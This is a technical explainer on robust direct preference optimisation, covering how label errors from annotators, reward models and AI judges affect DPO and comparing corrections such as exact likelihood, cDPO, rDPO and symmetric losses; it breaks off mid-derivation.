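# Robust Preference Optimisation When Labels Come from Several Sources and Errors Depend on Content

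## How direct preference optimisation uses labels, and how labels go wrong

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. A developer starts with a model that already follows instructions, samples two answers to a prompt, and asks a person or another AI model which answer is better. Each comparison gives a preference pair, which consists of the prompt $x$, the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. Training then raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

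*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF fits a separate reward model to the comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on it. DPO skips both stages, which makes it easier to implement and more stable to train, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

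Standard DPO treats every label as correct. Real labels come from hired annotators, reward models and AI judges, which differ in reliability. Their mistakes often depend on the text, such as when they label an answer as better because it is longer. Robust preference optimisation covers methods for recovering the right preferences from such labels.

### From comparisons to a loss

The derivation starts from a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good it is. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

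$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the better answer has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance.

The next ingredient is the aim of training. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. RLHF looks for the model that earns the most reward without drifting far from the reference:

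$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of drift. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$\pi^*$ is the best model because the objective can be written as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best model is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, but nobody can compute it in practice because it is a sum over every possible answer.

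Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$ (with weights $\theta$), in the place of $\pi^*$ leaves a quantity that anyone can compute from four log-probabilities. It is the margin:

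$$m = \beta\,\big[ s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l) \big], \qquad s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

$s_\theta(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of answer $y$ relative to the reference model. A positive margin $m$ is consistent with the label, because it means that this amount is larger for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded label is $\sigma(m)$, so maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss $-\log \sigma(m)$ for one pair.

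### Why a wrong label pulls hardest late in training

The slope of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The gradient for one pair is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big].$$

The bracketed term moves the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, and the factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights this update. A pair with $m = 2$, which the model already ranks as labelled, has weight 0.12. A pair with $m = -2$, which the model ranks the opposite way, has weight 0.88, about seven times as much.

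This weighting is useful when the labels are right, because training concentrates on what the model has not yet learned. A developer can't simply drop the weight, because Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the language model degenerate.

Now let one label in ten be wrong. At the first step the model equals the reference, every margin is zero and every pair has weight 0.5, so the wrong labels supply 10% of the total weight. Suppose that training goes well, and the model reaches a margin of 2 in favour of the truly better answer on every pair. The correctly labelled pairs then sit at $m = 2$ and the wrongly labelled ones at $m = -2$. The wrong labels' share of the weight has become

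$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.88}{0.1 \times 0.88 + 0.9 \times 0.12} \approx 45\%.$$

The two groups balance at a margin of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. If the model can't tell them apart, it stops there, with the right ranking but a smaller margin than clean labels would give. A large network can often tell them apart by memorising individual pairs, and then the heavy weight on each wrong label drives it to fit the mistake. (Equal margins everywhere are an idealisation, but the direction of the effect does not depend on it.) The weight never exceeds 1, so no single pair can dominate the rest. But it stays near 1 when the model strongly disagrees with a label, and late in training those pairs are the most likely to be mislabelled.

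### Honest randomness is not label error

Under the Bradley–Terry model, some labels favour the worse answer even when there are no label errors. With a reward gap of 1, 27% of labels do, and DPO needs those labels to infer that the gap is 1 rather than 5. A label error is a recorded label that reverses the preference it should record. The flip rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability of such an error.

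Label flips differ visibly from the Bradley–Terry model's own randomness on easy pairs, where one answer is much better than the other. At a reward gap of 6, the model's randomness alone gives the worse answer about one label in 400. If 20% of labels are also flipped, the worse answer gets about one label in five, and its share never falls below 20% however large the gap. No choice of rewards in the Bradley–Terry model reproduces that lower limit.

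Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, formally define both cases. In "ε-mislabeled" data, each label has probability $\varepsilon$ of being reversed. In "ω-uncertain" data, the better answer is preferred with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\omega)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap, so a larger $\omega$ brings every choice closer to 50/50. This uncertainty is fairly benign in principle because it is equivalent to Bradley–Terry with all rewards divided by $\omega$. The ranking stays the same, and DPO learns the policy it would have learned with a larger $\beta$.

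People do not always fit either definition. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that someone who picks answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is worth training on. They separate this from two cases that look similar in the data. Sometimes there is no preference at all: one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. And sometimes the variation tracks something a model should not learn, such as wording. Another annotator gave a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100 under one phrasing and 0 under another. (Two people with different tastes can also give opposite labels without either being wrong.)

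### What kinds of error occur

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) makes the simplest assumption, that every label has the same probability $\varepsilon < 1/2$ of being flipped, regardless of the prompt or who judged it. An annotator who accidentally hits the wrong key once in twenty comparisons makes errors like this.

But flip rates usually differ by source, meaning whoever or whatever produced the label. A source's reliability $\eta$ is one minus its flip rate. If half of a dataset comes from a source with a 5% flip rate and half from one with 35%, the average is 20%, which is wrong for every pair. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tested the consistency of AI judges by showing them the same two answers in both orders. One Qwen judge reversed its verdict on 44.6% of items, another Qwen judge on 24.5% and Google's Gemma on 23.7%. If each pair has a right answer, one of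 two opposite verdicts must be wrong, so these judges' error rates, averaged over the two orders, are at least about 22%, 12% and 12%.

Errors can also depend on the content of the answers, which is called content-aware noise. The standard example is length bias. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it among common faults in preference data, along with labels that favour a fluent answer over a correct one. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues, 2025) models such data as a mixture in which a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels follows a biased preference and the rest follow the true one.

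A small calculation shows why this is worse than uniform flips. Suppose the better answer in each of two pairs should win 90% of the time, but 20% of labels go to the longer answer regardless of quality. The better answer then wins 92% of the time in the pair where it is longer and 72% in the pair where it is shorter. DPO would infer reward gaps of 2.4 and 0.9, when both are really 2.2. Ten times as many labels would make the estimates of 92% and 72% more precise but would not reduce the bias towards longer answers.

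Some bad pairs contain no ranking mistake. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, call low-quality text pointwise noise and wrong rankings pairwise noise. In their film-review example, a review full of meaningless chatter is pointwise noise, and a poor review ranked above a good one is pairwise noise. They tested pointwise noise by adding it to the fine-tuning that produces the reference model, leaving the preference labels unchanged. A smaller $\beta$, which lets the model move further from its poor starting point, then gave better results. But when 40% of pairs were reversed, lowering $\beta$ did not restore performance to the level of a model trained on clean data.

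Both kinds occur in real conversations. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied Anthropic-HH, a public dataset in which people picked the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. In one conversation, the user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked what else the assistant would recommend. The annotator wrongly chose a reply that kept talking about board games over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. In another, both replies helped the user plan a burglary. Annotators had to choose one because they had no option for "both are bad", so the label is close to random and either reply is a bad one to learn from.

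### How common errors are

The widely quoted figure of 20–40% for preference noise comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). They compiled disagreement rates from earlier papers rather than measuring the figure themselves. Those rates were 19–37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots; 21–37% for reward models on four datasets; and 15% to about 41% for AI judges, depending on the task.

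The disagreement rate between two labellers can overstate their error rates, because either one may be wrong when they disagree. If both err independently at the same rate $\varepsilon$, they disagree on a share $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ of pairs, so disagreement of 20–40% corresponds to error rates of only 11–28%. Disagreement can also understate error when labellers make the same mistakes. For example, two labellers who both favour longer responses will agree on the wrong label when the longer response is worse, and the disagreement rate will not include that error.

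For a more direct check, Yeh and colleagues had three members of their laboratory re-label 160 pairs from Anthropic-HH by hand. The majority preferred the rejected answer in 25% of pairs and judged both answers bad in another 25%. With 160 pairs, each figure has a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way, and agreement among the three was only moderate (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Plain mislabelling explained just 2% of the pairs on which they disagreed. Most of the other disagreements arose because the questions were subjective, or because the labellers valued different qualities or were not equally strict.

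Automatic detection covers far more data than checking by hand but gives less certainty about each label. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a tool that looks for labels likely to be wrong, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of Anthropic-HH and 48% of SHP. Nobody verified the flags. A classifier that could not predict the labels at all would disagree with about half of them, so the SHP figure may reflect how hard those preferences are to predict more than how many labels are wrong. The 39% for Anthropic-HH lies between the hand check's two figures, 25% for reversed labels alone and 50% with the "both are bad" pairs included.

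Jha measured disagreement between crowd workers and experts more cautiously, using MultiPref, a dataset in which two of each judged every pair. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. This is best read as a lower bound, since pairs on which each group agrees internally tend to be easier. Over the whole dataset, the rate ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how ties within a group are broken.

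Label accuracy also depends on how the labels are collected. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares labels from different procedures with a set that humans had verified. Labels that AI models produced under human guidance matched the verified labels on 87% of objective questions and 77% of subjective ones. Retrieving relevant examples for the AI labeller raised those figures to 93% and 84%. Human annotators without AI help did worse than the guided AI, especially on objective questions.

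Even a single annotator can be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that when the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of cases in the PRISM dataset and 36% in PluriHarms. These are ratings rather than comparisons, so they do not convert into a flip rate. They do show errors leaning one way, since the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated content as less harmful than the more consistent half did, by 13 points on average.

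Most of these measurements fit a flip rate between 10% and 30% for crowd-labelled conversations, but carefully curated datasets may have far fewer errors.

### What errors cost

Gao and colleagues measured how label noise affects DPO in a controlled setting. They treated a large reward model's preferences between responses as correct, flipped a chosen share of these labels, and trained T5-Large, a small language model with 770 million parameters, on them by DPO. They then used the same reward model to measure the win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained model beat the model it started from. When fewer than 30% of labels were flipped, a ten-point increase in noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise and did harm only when the labels were completely random.

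They also found that three types of noise did similar damage: uniform flips, choices that became more random as rewards got closer, and random errors in the reward estimates. None of the three favours any property of the text, so the finding does not apply to a bias towards length.

Im and Li offer a theoretical explanation of why the damage appears only at high flip rates. They prove that when flips are uniform and prompts separate clearly by which answer is right, a model's ranking errors on new pairs stay near zero until the flip rate is close to one half. With more training pairs, the flip rate can get closer to one half before errors rise. When the prompts overlap more, reaching the same accuracy takes many more pairs. The proof covers only early training, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. At that stage the weights $\sigma(-m)$ have not spread far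 apart, and wrong labels have little more than their proportional share of influence. That share grows in longer training runs, which the proof does not cover.

The harm done by wrong labels is harder to measure in real datasets, because nobody knows which labels are wrong. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, measured it indirectly by cleaning four datasets with various methods, training Llama-3-8B by DPO on the raw and cleaned versions, and comparing the models. The most dependable method removed every pair whose label was contradicted by a majority of six reward models. On 65% to 77% of test prompts, GPT-4o judged the resulting models at least as good as the ones trained on raw data. These figures count ties in the cleaned model's favour, so they somewhat overstate the gain. A reward model that was not among the six also scored the cleaned models higher on all four datasets.

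Reversing the suspect labels usually worked less well than removing the pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removal raised the average reward score from 6.3 to 8.5, while reversal lowered it to 3.2. Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that the vote had marked in another dataset, HelpSteer2, and found that many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data attached. Reversing the labels on such a pair does not improve the answers, and some of the marked labels were already correct.

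PKU-SafeRLHF gained the most from removal, yet Cleanlab flagged the smallest share of its labels, 1.4%. This may be because its labels follow a consistent rule that the six reward models disagree with. Cleanlab looks for labels that are out of line with the rest of the data, so it would flag few labels in such a dataset.

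## Correcting for a single flip rate

The simplest corrections assume that the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is the same for every label and that the developer knows it. Three losses follow from this assumption, and two of them change DPO's loss in opposite directions, although both are meant to make training robust to the same errors.

### The exact likelihood

A recorded label can arise in two ways. Either the labeller preferred the recorded winner and the label survived, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m)$, or the labeller preferred the other answer and the label flipped, which has probability $\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)$. The loss is the negative logarithm of the sum:

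$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exact}}(m) = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

DPO's loss grows without limit as the model disagrees more strongly with a label. This one levels off at $-\log \varepsilon$, which is 1.61 for a flip rate of 20%. Its gradient weight, the factor that was $\sigma(-m)$ in DPO, is

$$\sigma(-m) \cdot \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon},$$

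as Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, derive for a version in which $\varepsilon$ differs from pair to pair. The fraction is close to zero when the model ranks a pair firmly against its label. At $m=-4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, DPO's weight of 0.98 shrinks to 0.05. In effect, training discounts a label that strongly contradicts the model as a probable mistake. That removes the heavy late pull of wrong labels, but it also means that a model which has gone firmly wrong on a pair will learn little from a correct label.

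Given many labels, the exact likelihood also recovers the right margin. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 2.20. Flipping 20% of labels cuts A's recorded share to $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives that plain DPO converges to the log-odds of the recorded share, which here gives a margin of only 1.05. The exact likelihood reaches its minimum where the predicted recorded share is 74%, which happens only at the true value, $\sigma(m) = 0.9$.

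### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed a simpler loss in a 2023 note. Write $L(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. With the sign reversed, this gives an upper bound on the exact loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exact}}(m) \;\le\; (1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) + \varepsilon\,L(-m) \;=\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}(m).$$

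Conservative DPO (cDPO) minimises the bound. Since $L(-m) = L(m) + m$, the loss is simply $L(m) + \varepsilon m$, which is DPO plus a charge of $\varepsilon$ for every unit of margin. Its gradient weight is $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$, and this reaches zero at

$$m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

or 1.39 for a flip rate of 20%. Above that margin the weight is negative and training pulls the margin back down.

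This ceiling is useful because most datasets have only one label for each pair, and a large network can memorise every label, right or wrong. With cDPO, raising a margin past 1.39 does not reduce the loss. However, the ceiling also limits the margins on correctly labelled pairs.

cDPO does not recover the clean preference. In the example above, the recorded share of 74% already contains the effect of the flips, and cDPO mixes in another 20% of reversed labels. Its target is $0.8 \times 0.74 + 0.2 \times 0.26 = 64\%$, a margin of 0.59. That is further from the true 2.20 than plain DPO's 1.05. The ranking of the two answers survives, so cDPO is better understood as a guard against overfitting than as an estimate of what people prefer. The bound is also loosest where it matters most. At $m = -4$, where the label is probably wrong, the exact loss is 1.56 and the cDPO loss is 3.22.

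*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) raises a different objection, that a policy can fit preference probabilities accurately and still produce poor text. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, much of the training data lay in a low-reward region. The policy learned by cDPO also peaked there, while DPO's policy put weight on high-reward actions. The paper proposes multiplying each margin by $2\hat p - 1$, where $\hat p$ is the estimated probability that the first answer is better. If the only uncertainty is a single flip rate, $\hat p$ equals $1-\varepsilon$ for every pair and the method reduces to DPO with a smaller $\beta$, so it can help only when $\hat p$ varies between pairs.

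### Robust DPO

Robust DPO (rDPO), the method that Chowdhury and colleagues introduced, subtracts the reversed loss where cDPO adds it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) - \varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = L(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

So cDPO penalises a large margin and rDPO rewards one. The reason for the subtraction is that it makes the loss unbiased: averaged over the random flips, it equals the DPO loss on the clean label. To see this, let $m$ be the margin in favour of the answer that the labeller really preferred. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the record is right and its margin is $m$. With probability $\varepsilon$ the record is reversed and its margin is $-m$. The expected loss is therefore

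$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)L(m) - \varepsilon L(-m)\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)L(-m) - \varepsilon L(m)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The terms in $L(-m)$ cancel, leaving $L(m)$ multiplied by $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2$. This factor equals $1-2\varepsilon$, which cancels the denominator, so the result is $L(m)$.

Take $m = 1.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Then $L(1.5) = 0.20$ and $L(-1.5) = 1.70$, and the four losses on the recorded label are:

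- plain DPO: 0.20
- exact likelihood: $-\log(0.8 \times 0.818 + 0.2 \times 0.182) = 0.37$
- cDPO: $0.8 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 1.70 = 0.50$
- rDPO: $(0.8 \times 0.20 - 0.2 \times 1.70)/0.6 = -0.30$

If the same label had been flipped, the rDPO loss would be 2.20. The average, $0.8 \times (-0.30) + 0.2 \times 2.20$, is 0.20, the clean DPO loss. But the standard deviation is 1.0, five times that loss.

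The gradient weights show how differently the losses train. These are for a flip rate of 20%:

| Margin on the recorded label | DPO | Exact likelihood | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 1.32 |
| −1.5 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 1.15 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.18 | 0.35 |

rDPO's weight is $\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so at this flip rate it never falls below 0.33. It puts more weight than DPO on every label, right or wrong, and relies on the correct ones outnumbering the others. Suppose the model has a margin of 4 in favour of the better answer. The 80% of correct labels pull the margin up with a combined weight of 0.28, and the 20% of wrong ones pull it down with 0.26. The difference, about 0.02, is what DPO would apply to clean data.

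That balance requires the model to treat right and wrong labels alike. If it can memorise individual pairs, it can keep lowering the rDPO loss, which falls towards minus infinity as the margin on a recorded label grows. rDPO can be read as ordinary DPO with a target probability. For a pair with a single label and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the target is $(1-0.2)/0.6 = 133\%$, which no margin can reach. Overstating the flip rate can also push the target above 100%, even with unlimited data. If the true rate is 10%, a response that people prefer 95% of the time is recorded as preferred 86% of the time. With $\varepsilon$ set to 20%, the target is $(0.86 - 0.2)/0.6 = 110\%$.

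This weakness was already known from image classification and similar tasks, where the correction predates rDPO. Natarajan, one of rDPO's three inventors, published it for two-class problems with other colleagues in 2013. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) extended it to many classes as "backward correction", which multiplies the vector of losses by the inverse of a matrix of flip probabilities. The paper noted that the corrected loss can be negative, and suggested mixing the matrix with the identity before inverting it as a more conservative choice. With two labels, this amounts to entering a lower flip rate. The exact likelihood corresponds to "forward correction", which predicts the noisy label instead of undoing the noise. Backward correction seemed to have the better theory, but forward correction gave higher accuracy on true labels in two sets of experiments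 that *Skeptical Deep Learning with Distribution Correction* (2018) reviews.

Chowdhury and colleagues criticise both the exact likelihood and cDPO as biased, because neither loss equals the clean DPO loss on average. This bias matters little for the exact likelihood, which has its minimum in the same place as the clean loss, given enough data and a flexible enough model. It matters more for cDPO, because it moves the minimum.

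Developers can switch between cDPO and rDPO very easily, which is risky because raising the same setting penalises large margins under cDPO but rewards them under rDPO. In TRL, an open-source training library, the loss type "robust" selects rDPO and the argument `label_smoothing` sets the flip rate, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* says the same argument turns on cDPO.

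### rDPO's guarantee and first tests

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO's estimate of the model's parameters has an error of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of preference pairs. The shortfall in reward, compared with the best possible policy, is of the same order. Since $n$ appears under a square root, matching the accuracy of clean data takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

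The result rests on several assumptions:

- **Choice model:** true preferences follow Bradley–Terry, and $\varepsilon$ is known, below one half and the same for every pair.
- **Log-linear policy:** the log-probability of an answer is, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of fixed features. This describes a language model in which only the last layer is trained.
- **Coverage:** answers sampled from the reference model vary along every feature direction, so that the data contain some evidence about each parameter.
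- **Bounded parameters and features:** these keep every margin finite.

The last assumption rules out the runaway margins described above, so the theorem does not guarantee that a large network will avoid them. In the version for neural policies, the error does not shrink to zero as the data grow. The bound also has a hidden constant that grows exponentially with the largest margin the policy class allows. The theorem assumes the flip rate is known, but in practice Chowdhury and colleagues recommend choosing it by cross-validation.

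Their first experiment used film reviews from IMDb. A GPT-2-large model completed the openings of reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, with higher scores for more positive text. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, took 10,000 of them for training, and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO on clean labels also scored 0.99. At this flip rate, cDPO caps the margin at only 0.41, which may explain why it did worse than uncorrected DPO.

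Applying the same corrections to a separate reward model, followed by reinforcement learning, gave a different ranking. The cDPO-style loss now helped, raising the reward from 0.78 to 0.87, and the rDPO-style loss raised it to 0.94.

The second experiment used Anthropic's helpful-harmless conversations, where the true flip rate is unknown. They tried four values of $\varepsilon$ for rDPO, found 0.1 the best, and used it for cDPO too. With Llama-2-7B and GPT-4 as the judge, training improved the win rate against the dataset's chosen answers by 51% for rDPO, 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO. With GPT-2-large and a Llama judge, the figures were 24%, 22% and 18%. The comparison slightly favours rDPO because they tuned $\varepsilon$ for it alone. They give no error margins.

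These first tests of rDPO used models that are small and old by today's standards. Later comparisons are less favourable. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, rDPO recovered only part of the performance lost to flipped labels, and cDPO recovered none, although both were given the true flip rate.

### When errors depend on the order of the answers

A single flip rate can also cover a common fault, the tendency to favour whichever answer comes first. Suppose a labeller errs on 5% of pairs when the first answer is better and on 35% when the second is. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that in preference learning such asymmetric flips are equivalent to symmetric ones.

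The argument starts from the fact that the margin changes sign when the two answers swap places. Swapping the answers and reversing the label therefore leaves the loss unchanged, so a developer can shuffle the positions in a finished dataset without affecting training. After shuffling, "first" and "second" mean nothing, and errors in both directions have the same rate:

$$\varepsilon = \pi\,\varepsilon_1 + (1-\pi)\,\varepsilon_2,$$

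where $\pi$ is the share of pairs whose first answer was better, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are the error rates when the first and the second answer was better. If the order was random to begin with, $\pi$ is one half, and the labeller above has an overall flip rate of 20%. An ordinary classifier of cats and dogs has no such symmetry, because there is no way to turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog by swapping its parts.

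The equivalence holds only if the original order is arbitrary. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's, whatever their quality. If GPT-4's answer always comes first, the errors appear to depend on position. But a model can recognise GPT-4's style even after the answers are shuffled, so it still learns to prefer that style. These flips depend on content, and no single rate describes them.

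### Losses that need no flip rate

Nishimori and colleagues use the equivalence to support another approach, which replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a symmetric one. A loss $\ell$ is symmetric if $\ell(m) + \ell(-m)$ is a constant $K$. An example is the sigmoid loss, $\ell(m) = \sigma(-m)$, for which $K = 1$. When a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels flips, the expected loss becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon K.$$

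This is the clean loss, scaled down and shifted by a constant, so it has the same minimum. The developer does not need to know $\varepsilon$. DPO's loss fails the condition because $L(m) + L(-m)$ grows with the size of the margin, from 1.39 at $m=0$ to 4.04 at $m = 4$. (rDPO approaches a symmetric loss at high flip rates. As $\varepsilon$ nears one half, the term that is linear in $m$ swamps the rest, and a straight line is symmetric.)

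The sigmoid loss has a gradient weight of $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.25 at a margin of zero and 0.02 at margins of 4 and −4. As with the exact likelihood, labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions therefore have little effect on the gradient.

With a symmetric loss, though, a model learns only which answer is better, not by how much. If people prefer the better answer 60% of the time in one pair and 99% of the time in another, the sigmoid loss is lowest at an infinite margin for both. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a correct ranking is enough for the trained policy to earn more true reward than the reference model. This is a weaker goal than DPO's, which is the best trade-off between reward and drift from the reference model. The proof also assumes unlimited data.

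They first tested the idea on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit is the better one. With 40% of labels flipped, a network trained with the logarithmic loss ranked 58% of new pairs correctly, compared with 69% for the sigmoid loss and 71% for the ramp loss, a piecewise-linear alternative. Symmetry alone does not guarantee good results, since the straight-line loss is also symmetric but reached only 78% with no flips, while the others reached about 90%.

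The gains on language models were smaller. Llama-3.2-3B was trained on 20,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH and 20,000 from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated labels, and GPT-4o-mini compared the results with reference answers. On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss's win rate fell from 63.3% with no added flips to 60.7% with 40% of labels flipped, while DPO's fell from 60.3% to 55.5%. On Anthropic-HH, the sigmoid loss led DPO by 1.3 points with no added flips and by 2.5 points at 40%. Much of the advantage was therefore present without added noise, either because the original labels contain errors or because the loss suits these data for some other reason.

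rDPO, with the true rate supplied, stayed within half a point of DPO throughout. Training lasted one epoch, so the model saw each pair once. At a margin of zero, each of these losses gives every pair the same weight, so they all start in the same direction, and a short run may leave them little room to diverge.

### How many flips plain DPO tolerates

Early in training, plain DPO may need no correction to rank answers well, according to the theorem of Im and Li. They prove it for a simplified case in which each prompt has two possible one-token answers. The model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters on a sphere, one for each correct answer. A parameter $\gamma$ measures how concentrated each cluster is, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. If the clusters point in sufficiently different directions and the flip rate satisfies

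$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}\right),$$

then with high probability the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most a constant times

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right).$$

The flip rate appears in the condition but not in the bound. The exponent is large in magnitude for real models. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama, it is about −6 at $\gamma = 1/8$ and −82 at $\gamma = 1/2$. In less favourable data, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$. This growth depends on the flip rate $\varepsilon$ in the same way as rDPO's guarantee, because in both cases correct labels outnumber wrong ones by only a fraction $1-2\varepsilon$ of all labels, and this excess has to stand out from random variation.

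The theorem also covers IPO and SLiC, two relatives of DPO that use a squared loss and a hinge loss respectively. It does not cover cDPO or rDPO, and Im and Li leave the comparison with noise-robust losses to future work.

Im and Li tested the prediction on statements that do or do not express a given attitude, with flip rates from 0 to 50%. Llama-3.1-8B separates the two classes much better for statements about acausal trade (deals between agents who cannot communicate) than for statements about removing safety precautions. The distance between the classes' average representations is 18.3 for the first topic and 5.1 for the second. As predicted, accuracy held up to a higher flip rate on the first topic. A smaller Llama model had less separation on both topics and was the least robust, while an instruction-tuned one had the most separation and was the most robust. They suggest measuring this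 distance before training and using a robust method when it is small.

### Two sources under one average

The earlier example dataset has two equal-sized sources, with flip rates of 5% and 35%. A developer who does not know which source gave each label might use the average, 20%, for all of them. Im and Li expect their theorem to hold with the average rate when each pair has its own probability of being flipped. Whether the average also works for rDPO depends on how the pairs were divided between the sources.

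Repeating the unbiasedness calculation for a pair with true flip rate $e$, when rDPO uses $\bar\varepsilon$, gives an expected loss of

$$L(m) + \frac{e - \bar\varepsilon}{1 - 2\bar\varepsilon}\,m.$$

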